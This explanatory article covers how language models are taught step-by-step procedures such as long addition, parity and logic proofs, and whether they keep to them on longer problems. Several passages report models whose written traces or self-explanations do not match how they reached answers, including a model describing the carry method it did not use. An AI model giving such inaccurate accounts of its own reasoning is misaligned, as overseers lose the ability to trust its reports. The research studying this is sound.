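# Teaching language models explicit procedures, and whether they keep to them on harder problems

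## What it means to teach a model a procedure, and what makes a problem harder

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. A *taught procedure* is a sequence of steps that people write out and show to such a model. For example, they might show it some short problems worked through with the long addition that children learn in school. Researchers want to know whether the model then carries out the same steps on problems longer or harder than the ones it saw.

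Whether a model keeps to a procedure on harder problems matters to people who oversee AI systems, because they can write a procedure and check the model's use of it only on problems they understand themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses training an AI on a task that people can grade and relying on the ability to carry over to related research tasks on which human judgement is unreliable. The paper objects that if nobody can grade the harder task, nobody can directly measure whether the ability has carried over. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) lists a related approach, easy-to-hard generalization, in which developers train an evaluator on easier problems and use it to supervise harder ones. Arithmetic avoids the measurement problem because a calculator gives the right answer for numbers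 of any length, but results from arithmetic may not hold for research tasks.

### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Introduction to Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example "The cat sat on the", after which a model might give "mat" a probability of 0.41, "floor" 0.19 and "sofa" 0.11. The program uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The text the model has already written, including any mistakes, is therefore part of the input for its next token. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once.

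The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes training as guessing, checking and updating. The training program gives the model the word "Mary", and the model assigns probabilities to possible next words. The program compares these with the word that follows in the text, "had", and changes the weights to make "had" more probable. It then repeats the process with "Mary had", and so on through an enormous quantity of text.

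There are two common ways to teach a procedure to a model that has already been trained. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on examples of a particular task, which changes its weights. In *in-context learning*, the model learns the task from examples or instructions in the prompt. Its weights stay the same, so it retains nothing once the prompt is removed. The amounts of material differ greatly. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models on 100,000 sums, while in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) put three worked sums into a prompt. They used an *algorithmic prompt*, in which worked examples spell out and explain every step of an algorithm.

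A model can learn different things from the same material depending on whether it is fine-tuned on it or given it in the prompt. After fine-tuning on a statement like "B's mother is A", a model may fail to answer "Who is A's son?", although it answers such questions readily when the statement is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model. They also ran a preliminary test on an invented procedure for transforming mathematical-looking expressions, somewhat like taking a derivative. The test included combinations of rules that did not appear in the examples. In-context learning, where the model sees the examples in its prompt, did better than fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples. The test does not show what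 happens when a problem simply gets longer.

### Long addition on a scratchpad

A *scratchpad* is text in which a model writes intermediate results before its final answer. Nye and colleagues proposed it because a model does a fixed amount of calculation before each token. If it has to answer immediately, it cannot do more calculation for a hard sum than for an easy one. With a scratchpad, it can write for as long as the problem requires and refer back to earlier results. People can also read the scratchpad to find where a calculation went wrong.

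For 29 + 57, the model receives the problem with spaces between the digits, so that each digit is a separate token. Between one marker that opens the scratchpad and another that closes it, the model has to write four lines:

```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
2 + 5 , 6 C: 1
, 8 6 C: 0
0 8 6
```

In the top line, the model copies the problem. "C" stands for the carry, which is 0 because no column has been added yet. For the second line, the model adds the last digits, 9 and 7, and the carry to get 16, so it writes 6 after the comma and sets the carry to 1. The digits 2 and 5 remain in front of the comma. In the third line, it adds them and the carry, 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, and writes the 8 to the left of the 6. Nothing remains in front of the comma, and the carry is 0. In the last line, it writes this carry in front of the result. After closing the scratchpad, the model drops the leading zero and gives its answer,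 8 6.

These lines are a *trace*, the written record of the steps. The word covers both the records people show a model and those the model produces.

Now take a sum of two ten-digit numbers, 4,738,291,056 + 2,894,617,385. The same procedure begins like this:

```
4 7 3 8 2 9 1 0 5 6 + 2 8 9 4 6 1 7 3 8 5 , C: 0
4 7 3 8 2 9 1 0 5 + 2 8 9 4 6 1 7 3 8 , 1 C: 1
4 7 3 8 2 9 1 0 + 2 8 9 4 6 1 7 3 , 4 1 C: 1
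```

The scratchpad goes on for nine more lines and ends in 7,632,908,441. No single addition is harder than before, because a column can add up to at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. But the scratchpad grows from four lines to twelve, and the lines are longer because the model has to copy all the digits it has not yet used. Including carries, the scratchpad contains 15 digits for 29 + 57 and 187 for the ten-digit sum. Most of the extra work is copying. The model also has to find the last digit of the first number in the middle of a long line and keep going until no digits remain.

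Adding a ninth column may be a new kind of task for a model, though it wouldn't be for a child who understands the rule. Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers of one to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten digits. Models with a scratchpad did better on these longer numbers than models without one. Success on problems longer than any shown in training or in the prompt is called *length generalization*.

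### What makes a problem harder

In long addition, several things grow together. Other tasks let researchers separate them.

A longer input means more to read and copy. The number of steps it adds depends on the procedure. Adding two numbers takes one step per column, so twice as many digits means twice as many steps. School multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Two ten-digit numbers therefore require 100 single-digit products, while adding them takes ten column steps.

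The number of steps can also rise while the input stays short. Suppose a clock's hour hand points to three and the model must move it forward five hours, forty times. The problem fits on one line, but working through it takes forty steps. At each step, the model needs to keep only the current hour, a number from 1 to 12.

That number is the *state*, which is what the model must know at a given moment to continue. With twelve clocks and instructions that each move one of them, the state is twelve numbers. A single step is as easy as before, but the model must now change one number and keep the other eleven the same. In long addition, the state is the unused digits, the digits of the result so far, and the carry.

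A step may also need a result from further back. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, built a test that varies this distance separately from the number of steps. Each problem starts with two numbers, S1 and S2, and every step computes a new value from earlier ones. In one short example, S3 = S1 + S2, S4 = S3 − S2, S5 = S4 / S2, S6 = S5 × S3, and S7 = S6 − S4. If S1 is 6 and S2 is 3, the steps give 9, 6, 2, 18 and 12. To compute S7, the model needs S6, the 18 it has just written, and S4, the 6 from two steps earlier. The procedures had 5 to 95 steps, and the limit on how far back a step could draw its values ranged from one position to seven.

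How people write the procedure affects which of these difficulties the model faces. The addition scratchpad copies the entire state into every line, so the model needs to look back only one line. A scratchpad that recorded only the new digit and the carry would be much shorter, but the model would have to find the right pair of digits in the original problem at every step.

Older experiments were also limited by the space available for writing. Nye and colleagues used only problems whose scratchpad fitted into 512 tokens. Zhou and colleagues stopped at 19-digit answers because their model, with a context window of 8,000 tokens, began to run out of room. Jiang gives about a million tokens as the normal context window in August 2026, so those stopping points reflect the models available in 2021 and 2022.

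### Right answers, right traces and the taught steps

"The model can add ten-digit numbers" may mean that its answers are right, that every line of its written trace is the one the procedure prescribes, or that it did the steps it was taught and got its answer from them. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Answers are the easiest to check, and according to *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), few if any evaluations of reasoning models check anything else. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues against this practice on the grounds that most problems have many possible solution paths. A correct answer does not show whether a system constructed correct steps or exploited a shortcut.

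A large share of a model's correct answers can come with invalid traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined grade-school mathematics problems for which a program can check the trace. In one group of results, 20 of 4,047 correct answers (0.5%) had an invalid trace. In two other groups the shares were 7.5% and 31.6%, and the share grew on problems with more operations. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a similar pattern for planning problems. Even after training on correct traces, models produced correct plans with invalid traces, and did so more often as the problems became harder. On harder problems, a correct answer is therefore weaker evidence that the steps were valid.

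Whether a trace counts as correct depends on the checker. The checker in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* does not verify which operation combines two quantities, so a trace can pass every check and still lead to a wrong answer.

Establishing that the model did the steps is harder still. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that works out the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. It wrongly computes the third side as 16, then writes that it is adding "the hypotenuse length of 13", and arrives at the correct perimeter of 30. Using the 16 would have given 33, so some part of the calculation that produced the answer is missing from the text.

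A model's correct description of a procedure also does not prove that the model used it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, examines the internal calculations of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One internal path estimated the sum while another determined its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. This case has limited bearing on scratchpads, because the model gave its description only afterwards and had no written steps to use. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's calculations.

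Researchers can better test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by changing an intermediate result. If the answer changes accordingly, it depends on that result, but if it stays the same, the model probably didn't use the written step. Zhou and colleagues ran a version of this test by planting errors in the worked examples of their prompt, to see whether the model would follow the faulty procedure or fall back on what it already knew about addition.

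### Slips and departures

When a trace is wrong, it matters how. A *slip* is a wrong result at a step that the model did attempt as prescribed. Suppose a model writes this for 29 + 57:

```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
2 + 5 , 5 C: 1
, 8 5 C: 0
0 8 5
```

It added 9 and 7 and got 15. Everything else is as it should be, and the answer is 85. A *departure* means skipping, replacing or stopping the prescribed steps. Another model might write this:

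```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
0 8 6
```

This model skipped both columns but still gave the correct answer, 86. A test that checks only answers would pass it and fail the model that followed the procedure but got the answer wrong. On a ten-digit sum, a model could also depart from the procedure by working through eight columns correctly and then stopping.

Panda and colleagues look for departures from the procedure by counting the numbered steps in a model's output and comparing the count with the number prescribed. Too few steps are a fairly clear sign of a departure. Too many can mean that the model repeated part of the work or continued past the end. The right number of steps with a wrong answer suggests a slip, though the model may instead have replaced one step with another, which counting can't detect.

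The useful measure for slips is *per-step accuracy*, the chance that the model does one step correctly, given that the steps before it were correct. Even when this accuracy is high, a long procedure gives the model many chances to fail. The definition requires the earlier steps to be correct because errors can spread. In the faulty trace above, the wrong 5 did not make the next column wrong, but a wrong carry would have. A model may also make more errors when its context already contains its own errors, which is called *self-conditioning*. If so, the wrong 5, which the model copies from line to line, could make a later mistake more likely even though no later column uses it.

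## Fine-tuning on written-out steps

Fine-tuning lets researchers control how much of a procedure appears in a model's training data. They can train one copy of a model on problems with only the answers, train another on the same problems with the steps written out, and test both on longer problems.

### Addition, polynomials and programs

Nye and colleagues made this comparison for addition in 2021. They started with models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters (weights), already trained on web pages and dialogue. They trained one version of each model to write the answer at once and another to write the long-addition scratchpad first. On new sums of the training lengths, one to eight digits, the scratchpad models succeeded once they passed a certain size, while the direct models failed even at 1 billion parameters. On 1,000 nine-digit and 1,000 ten-digit sums, the direct models failed completely,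 while the scratchpad models did better the larger they were.

A scratchpad model also gets more information from each training example, since it sees every intermediate result. To test whether this explained the gain, Nye and colleagues further trained models that had learned to use the scratchpad, this time to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training did not help significantly, so the models apparently had to write out the steps during the test to benefit from them.

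Sums of nine and ten digits are a weak test of transfer. A ten-digit sum has only two more columns than the longest sums in training, and the model has added columns like them many times. Its scratchpad is about one and a half times as long as for an eight-digit sum, while a twenty-digit sum's would be more than five times as long. A model whose method gets steadily worse with length could still get many ten-digit sums right. Some later tests go much further, such as those in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026), which include program traces about 60 times longer than the limit in training.

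Nye and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to evaluate polynomials. For −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the scratchpad lists the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) before the total, 5. After training on 10,000 polynomials, the model got 31.8% of new ones right when it answered directly and 50.7% with a scratchpad. The new polynomials had the same range of sizes as those in training, so the result shows that written steps help a model learn a task, but not whether they help it solve longer problems.

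For computer programs, the trace lists each line of code as it runs, followed by the variables' values. A model of about 137 billion parameters learned from 400 small, artificially generated programs and then predicted the output of new ones. Its accuracy was 20% when it answered directly and 41.5% when it wrote a trace.

The result was different for programs written by people. The training set had only 374 tasks, and a test task counted as solved if the model gave the correct output for all three of its inputs. The direct model solved 10.3% of tasks and the scratchpad model 5.1%. The scratchpad model got slightly more individual inputs right, 24.6% against 22.0%, but it wrote a fully correct trace for only 6.7% of inputs. Nearly three quarters of its correct outputs therefore followed a trace containing an error.

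More training data helped the scratchpad model. Nye and colleagues had the original model write 17,000 further programs, ran them to obtain correct traces, and trained on those too. The scratchpad model then solved 17.3% of tasks, while the direct model fell to 5.1%. After training on traces and single-line examples from other collections as well, the scratchpad model gave the correct output for 46.0% of inputs and a fully correct trace for 41.9%, a much smaller gap than before.

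A more recent attempt was less successful. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) reports fine-tuning QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on step-by-step explanations made from verified program traces. The training did not overcome the model's failures on tasks that require it to follow an algorithm's changing state and also reverse it.

### Parity and variable assignment

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested models on problems much longer than those in training. In their *parity* task, the model must decide whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. A simple procedure reads the string from left to right and keeps a running answer, 1 for odd and 0 for even, which stays a single digit however long the string gets. For 1 1 0 1 1, the running answers are 1 0 0 1 0, so the number of ones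 is even.

In *variable assignment*, the model receives a short Python program. Each line sets a variable to true or false, often by combining variables from earlier lines, and the model must give the value of the variable in the last line.

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Google's language model LaMDA with 244 million to 64 billion parameters. For parity, they trained on strings of 10 to 21 digits and tested on strings of up to 40. For variable assignment, they trained on programs of 3 to 8 operations and tested on programs of up to 19. Without a scratchpad, the models were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell rapidly at longer lengths. The drop was much the same in the largest model as in the smallest.

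To see how little the models had learned about longer programs, the researchers trained another model on programs with the lines in random order. Working through these programs line by line doesn't give the answer, so this model had to rely on other patterns. On longer programs, it did about as well as the models trained on ordered ones.

A further parity test suggests why size did not help. Anil and colleagues kept every string at 30 digits and varied only the number of ones. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones answered perfectly within that range but did no better than guessing on strings with fewer or more ones. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to count all the ones at once and match the count to an answer. A model that has learned to match 17 to odd and 18 to even still has no answer for 25. A larger model can learn the same shortcut, and because the shortcut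 already gives perfect answers in training, further training is unlikely to replace it.

Program length was a poor guide to difficulty for the same reason. Models could handle programs with more lines than any in training if the longest chain of dependent steps leading to the answer was no longer than in training, but they failed when that chain was longer.

More recent models have the same difficulty. In one experiment from *PAR* (2026), models had to keep track of the order of five items as a series of operations rearranged them. The training problems had at most 16 operations. Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were close to chance on problems 16 times as long.

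### Combining scratchpads, prompts and fine-tuning

Training on correct scratchpads did not solve the problem either. The scratchpad for parity contained the running answers, and the one for variable assignment repeated the program with the variable's current value added after each line. Fine-tuned models learned both formats at the training lengths but still did badly on longer problems. Anil and colleagues summarised the combinations they tried as follows ("prompting" means putting a few worked examples in the prompt).

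| Method | Short problems | Longer problems | Better with larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Prompting | Poor | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and prompting | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and scratchpad | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Prompting and scratchpad | Some success | Some success | Yes |
| All three | Near-perfect | Near-perfect, depending on the task | Yes |

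Prompting worked better than fine-tuning on longer problems only when the examples included a scratchpad. The researchers gave a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters a parity problem in ordinary English, in which each person in a series either flips a coin or leaves it alone. In one case, worked examples with three people were enough for the model to write a correct 20-step scratchpad. Later work extended this approach with algorithmic prompts.

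Fine-tuning the model on prompts that contained worked examples raised its accuracy on both short and long versions of the coin (parity) problem, but brought no such improvement on longer variable-assignment problems. Anil and colleagues suggest that this kind of fine-tuning strengthens an ability the model already has. Before fine-tuning, the model was good at the coin problem and poor at variable assignment, so it had to learn variable assignment from short examples. To check this explanation, they wrote the coin problem in an artificial format that the model handled badly before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model again failed on longer problems. They leave a more rigorous test to future work.

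### Why correct traces can teach the wrong rule

Anil and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models made mistakes even in the early steps of the scratchpad on strings longer than those in training. The length of the whole problem therefore affected how well they did each part of it. If the models failed only because longer procedures gave them more chances to slip, the first 20 steps on a 40-digit string should have been as accurate as the steps on a 20-digit string.

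One suspected cause of failure on longer strings was the position of the digits. If the model writes its running answers directly after the string, the digit it needs at each step is about 20 tokens back for a 20-digit string and about 40 tokens back for a 40-digit one. Even at the first step, the longer string requires the model to look farther back than it ever had to in training. Another suspected cause was the end-of-text marker, because training on short examples can lead a model to stop too soon.

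The researchers tested both by adding meaningless filler, so that all the problems had the same number of tokens and the digit the model needed was always the same distance away. This helped, but the models still had significant trouble with longer strings.

The researchers then hid everything the next step did not require. For example, if the string is 1 1 0 1 1 and the model has written 1 0 0, it needs only the last running answer, 0, and the fourth digit of the string, 1. They replaced the rest with filler, so the model saw "x x x 1 x" and "x x 0". Models trained and tested this way generalised perfectly to longer strings. Irrelevant digits in the string did more harm than old entries in the scratchpad.

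The models could evidently learn to update the running answer but had trouble finding the digit to update it with. When the researchers' program hides the other digits, it does that part of the procedure for the models, so they don't learn to find the digit themselves.

A correct trace shows the model what to write next but not where to get it, so different rules can produce the same next token on every training example. The rule "use the next digit that you have not used" works for any string. A rule that finds the digit by its distance may work only for strings of 10 to 21 digits, but it produces the same traces on those strings. Similarly, in long addition, "stop when no digits remain" and "stop after eight columns at the latest" give the same result on every sum of up to eight digits. More examples of the same lengths cannot distinguish these rules. Researchers need longer examples, or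 a trace format in which every step looks alike at any length.

Details of the training can also determine which rule a model learns. Anil and colleagues trained the same model on the same parity data with different learning rates (which control the size of each change to the weights) and batch sizes (the number of examples used for each change). The models fitted the training lengths about equally well but differed greatly on longer strings, so testing them only on short strings would not have shown which to choose.

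### Logic proofs in *Boule or Baguette?*

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) extended the comparison to newer models and a less uniform task. They built PITA, a collection of over 23 million logical statements, and trained models to decide whether each one is always true. For example, "if p, then p or q" is true whatever p and q stand for, but "if p, then q" is not.

The written steps come from a program that searches for a proof. It applies logical rules in a fixed order, and when an attempt fails, it returns to the most recent point with an untried alternative. The steps record each rule applied, its result, and each return to an earlier point. One set of models learned to write these steps before answering, while another learned to answer directly. Both were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested on statements with longer proofs.

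The collection has four groups, which differ in *breadth*, the number of distinct statements of a given size, and *depth*, the number of steps in the search. A boule, which is a round loaf, stands for a broad, shallow group, and a baguette for a narrow, deep one. One broad group allows all the usual logical connectives, and another only "if–then". The problems in a narrow group amount to checking whether an item occurs in a list. The deepest group concerns the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole must contain two pigeons. In the version used here, each pigeon may enter only some of the holes, and the proofs can become extremely long.

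The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder models on the longer problems. The models had 32 billion parameters, except in the pigeonhole group, where they had 7 billion. The last column shows how often a model reached its length limit without giving an answer.

| Statements | Direct answer | Proof first | Proof first, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
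| "If–then" only | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Item in a list | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Writing the proof helped on the broad groups and hurt on the narrow ones. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models followed the same pattern.

The gain on "if–then" statements is smaller than it looks. In training, 99% of these statements were true, but 85.7% of the longer test statements were false, so a model that had come to favour "true" would do badly. When true and false statements count equally, the advantage of writing a proof shrinks from about 42 percentage points to between 7.5 and 10.5. On the pigeonhole group, the direct models still score far higher by this measure, at 90.5% against at most 59.4% for the models that write proofs.

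Much of the pigeonhole failure came from traces that never reached an answer. Even when the models finished, they recognised only 57.9% of the false statements, compared with 80.9% for the direct models. Ending every trace in time would probably not have closed the gap.

Tong and colleagues also checked traces from 7-billion-parameter models with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. On longer statements with all connectives, 86 of 100 answers were right, and 72 of those had a trace that Lean accepted throughout. With "if–then" statements, 59 answers were right but only 23 had such a trace. For one of these statements, the model reproduced the prescribed trace token for token to a depth of 7, although the deepest example in its training had a depth of 4. This is direct evidence that a fine-tuned model can sometimes write out a taught procedure beyond the depth it was shown.

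To check whether proofs helped merely by providing more material to learn from, the researchers took models already trained on proofs and continued training them in two ways, with roughly the same number of additional tokens to learn. One branch kept writing proofs and the other learned to answer immediately. On longer statements with all connectives, median accuracy was 82% for the branch that wrote proofs and 69% for the other. On the pigeonhole group, where this test used a much smaller model, the medians were 2% and 48%. Writing the proof during the test therefore helped on the longer statements and hurt on the pigeonhole group, in addition to any effect of having trained on proofs.

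A simpler task offers one explanation. Tong and colleagues arranged symbols in separate chains (A → B → C and so on) and trained very small models to say whether one symbol leads to another. One model answered directly, and the other first listed all the symbols on the relevant chain. Training used symbols close together on a chain, and the test used symbols further apart. As the number of chains grew, the direct model did worse on distant pairs. The listing model produced the same kind of list for distant pairs as for nearby ones, and its accuracy stayed high. But longer chains meant longer lists, in which the one symbol that mattered was harder to detect. To handle chains twice as long, the direct model needed to be about twice as wide (width is the size of a model's internal lists of numbers), and the listing model about four times as wide. The analysis assumes that the list is correct,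 so it doesn't cover traces that never end, a major problem in the pigeonhole group.

Models also struggle with long solutions in other recent fine-tuning experiments. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions to sorting problems, with the state written after each swap. Fine-tuning helped less as the number of steps grew, and had almost no benefit beyond 40 steps. The solutions came from a search for the shortest sequence of swaps, but the training examples contained only the finished sequence, not the procedure for choosing each swap.

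In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. The best model solved 81% of the larger block-stacking puzzles. It had to write only the next arrangement of the blocks, given the current one and the goal, so it didn't have to search a growing scratchpad. The solutions were also only modestly longer, averaging about nine moves instead of six. On three other puzzles, the models solved almost none of the larger problems. They had mostly failed at the training sizes too, so those results are little evidence of how length affects performance.

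### What fine-tuning experiments can establish

This design can show cause and effect. When two copies of a model start with the same weights and train on the same problems, but only one sees written steps, a consistent difference between them comes from those steps. Repeated training runs make it less likely that the difference is due to chance. The cause of a difference between tasks is harder to establish. Tong and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that the pigeonhole statements differ from the others in vocabulary and text length as well as depth.

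These experiments are a poor guide to what large general-purpose models do. Those models have already been trained on arithmetic and code of many lengths, so outsiders usually cannot tell which problems are longer than the ones in training. Developers also often use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own traces and training rewards the successful ones, whereas the models in *Boule or Baguette?* learned from fixed traces. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's other abilities. Nye and colleagues' largest model solved 62% of a set of programming tasks before it was trained to trace programs and 54% afterwards. A failure after such training is evidence about that combination of model, data and training settings, and a larger model given the same procedure in its prompt may behave differently.

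## Changing the written steps so that they extend to longer problems

Anil and colleagues' parity models generalised perfectly to longer strings once a program hid every digit that the next step did not need. Other researchers have tried to get the same benefit by changing how the model writes its steps, so that the next step stays easy however long the problem is.

They write the trace as a series of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first state is the problem, and every state contains all that the model needs to write the next one. A single rule f then produces the whole trace:

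sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ)

On a longer problem the model applies f more times, but f stays the same. For parity, f combines the running answer with the next unused digit, so the model has only four combinations to learn.

A model can write a trace in this form and still fail on longer problems. Nye and colleagues' addition scratchpad has this form, but its lines get longer as the numbers do. In a sum of two 100-digit numbers, the first lines have more than 200 characters, and the model has to find the right two digits in them.

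### Turing Programs

*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) bases its traces on the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that is very simple but can in principle carry out any algorithm. The machine has a tape of cells with one symbol in each, and a head that stands at one cell. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table, which gives the symbol to write there, whether to move the head left or right, and the state to enter next. Because only one cell changes at a time, the tape after each step is a copy of the previous tape with one small edit.

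A *Turing Program* is a trace in the same style. Each line is a copy of the line before with a few small changes. Written this way, 29 + 57 looks like this:

```
29+57
2j+5h(1,6)
c+f(0,86)
86
```

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the two digits that the model is adding on that line. In the second line, j (9) and h (7) add up to 16, so the brackets contain a carry of 1 and a result of 6. In the third line, those two digits are gone and the next two are marked as c (2) and f (5). With the carry, they add up to 8, which the model writes in front of the 6. No digits remain and the carry is 0, so the last line is the answer. If one number runs out of digits before the other, the sign ^ takes its place.

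The information is almost the same as in Nye and colleagues' scratchpad. The main addition is the marking of digits that the model should drop from the next line. The next pair to add is immediately to the left of the marked digits.

Hou and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on such traces. They started from random weights, so the model had never seen any other text. The training sums used numbers with 2 to 50 digits. On 288 sums of two 100-digit numbers, the model got 98% exactly right. Each of these sums takes about 100 steps, so the per-step accuracy must have been around 99.98%. The model also did well when the two numbers had different lengths.

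The test gives good evidence that each step needed only the line before it. A full trace for a 100-digit sum has roughly 16,000 characters, but the model could take in only 500 tokens at once. As it wrote, the oldest tokens dropped out of its input, so it had little more than the last two lines to work from.

### The role of positional encoding

The trace was half of Hou and colleagues' method, and the other half was how the model encodes the positions of tokens. Their model is a *transformer*, the type of network behind most current language models. Its *attention heads* select earlier tokens and bring information from them to the current position. Its *positional encoding* gives the heads information about where the tokens are, such as how far back each one is, so it affects whether the heads learn to find a digit by its distance.

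Hou and colleagues used an encoding called Hard-ALiBi, which four of them had introduced in earlier work on copying long strings. In each layer, six of the 16 heads could attend only to the nearest tokens, with windows of one to six tokens. The others could attend to the whole context but received no explicit position information. A transformer with this encoding can copy a string by finding where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the original and writing the token that came next there. This works over any distance, provided that the same few tokens do not occur twice in the original string.

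The researchers compared several positional encodings, and also trained models to give the answer without a trace. Combining Hard-ALiBi with a Turing Program worked on sums well beyond the training lengths, but not completely reliably. Results on the longer sums varied considerably across five training runs with different random starting weights.

Others had extended addition to longer numbers by changing how the sum itself is written, without any intermediate steps. Hou and colleagues list several of these attempts, using 576 + 361 = 937 as the example.

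| Change to the format | How the sum looks | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed digits | 675+163=739 | 8 digits | 9 digits |
| Reversed digits with random spaces | 6 75+16 3=739 | 10 digits | 11 digits |
| A letter to label each column | a5b7c6+a3b6c1=a9b3c7 | 30 digits | 45 digits |
| Reversed digits, column letters and two special positional encodings | a6b7c5+a1b6c3=a7b3c9 | 40 digits | 100 digits |

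Reversing the digits lets the model begin with the column that people add first. The letters help it find digits that belong together by matching letters instead of counting. The last method extended further in proportion to its training than the Turing Program did, but its format is specific to addition. Hou and colleagues wanted a way to write steps that would suit any algorithm.

### Multiplication and random Turing machines

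For multiplication, the trace takes one digit of the first number at a time and multiplies the entire second number by it. The trace for 4324 × 135 begins like this:

```
4324*135
432e*135(0540~054,0)
43c*135(0270~032,40)
```

In the second line, 4 × 135 is 540. The last digit, 0, goes into the result and 54 is the carry. In the third line, 2 × 135 is 270, and adding the carry gives 324, so 4 goes in front of the 0 and 32 is the new carry.

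In training, the first number had 2 to 50 digits. The second number always had one digit in one experiment and three digits in another. When the first number had 100 digits, accuracy was 97.1% with a one-digit second number and 96.8% with a three-digit one. The second number's length stayed fixed within each experiment. A longer second number would have put a bigger multiplication on each line than any in training, and the rule would no longer have been the same at every size. Multiplying two long numbers by the school method would need a trace that breaks each of these products into smaller steps.

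Hou and colleagues also taught a model to fit a simple formula to data by *stochastic gradient descent*, which slightly corrects the formula after each data point. The model deletes each point from the trace after using it. After training on problems with up to 50 points, the model was right more than 95% of the time on problems with 80, counting answers within a small margin as correct.

A further experiment supports the word "universal" in the paper's title. The researchers generated ten random Turing machines, each with 5 modes and 15 symbols, and trained models to predict the next tape from the current one. The training tapes had 2 to 50 symbols, and the models' predictions were almost perfect on tapes two to three times as long. Since any algorithm can run on some Turing machine, this result suggests that the approach could extend to many tasks. The researchers also proved that transformers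 can implement most Turing Programs, which supports the same conclusion.

However, this experiment tested one step at a time, so it shows that models can apply a rule to a longer state, but not that they can apply it thousands of times in a row. A Turing machine often needs a great many steps because its head moves only one cell at a time. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that errors might accumulate. They also say that accuracy in some of their experiments fell soon after the problems became longer than those in training, and that the traces are too long and cumbersome for much practical use.

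Abbe and colleagues (2024) proposed a closely related format, the *inductive scratchpad*, in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* The model learns one rule for producing each state from the question and the previous state alone, as in a proof by induction. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, cite it in *To Infinity and Beyond* as showing that traces which keep each calculation local make learning efficient and allow length generalization.

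### Do models learn the rule or rely on similar cases?

A model could learn arithmetic without learning a general rule. It might answer 50 + 50 correctly because it has seen 49 + 50 and 50 + 51. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) call this case-based reasoning and present a test for it in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*.

They arranged all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, about 10,000, in a grid. They then removed a square of 441 sums around 50 + 50 and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the rest. A model that had learned the rule for addition should also answer the removed sums correctly. GPT-2 answered those near the edge of the square correctly but failed on those in the middle, where no similar sums had been in training.

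When the researchers instead removed 30% of the sums at random, which left every missing sum with close neighbours, the model got all of them right, so the amount of training data was not the problem. The model also succeeded when the square was only 10 by 10. The same kind of gap appeared in four other tasks, including addition in base nine and word problems about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits. Two larger models, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, also had gaps.

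Training on a scratchpad changed which sums the model failed on. It could now solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second sum has a carry, so its tens column is 4 + 4 + 1, and every sum with that column was in the missing square. In general, whether the model succeeded depended on whether it had seen each step before.

Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that a scratchpad does not teach rule-based reasoning. But by their own definition, the scratchpad model may have learned the rule for going through the columns while lacking one basic fact. They accept that anyone who adds by a rule has to know some facts, such as 2 + 7 = 9, and they count a model as rule-based if it needs only a limited set of facts that training can easily cover. A column of an addition has only 200 possibilities (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry). Ordinary training data would include them all, so a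 missing fact does not explain why scratchpad models fail on longer sums.

### Reciting the rule before applying it

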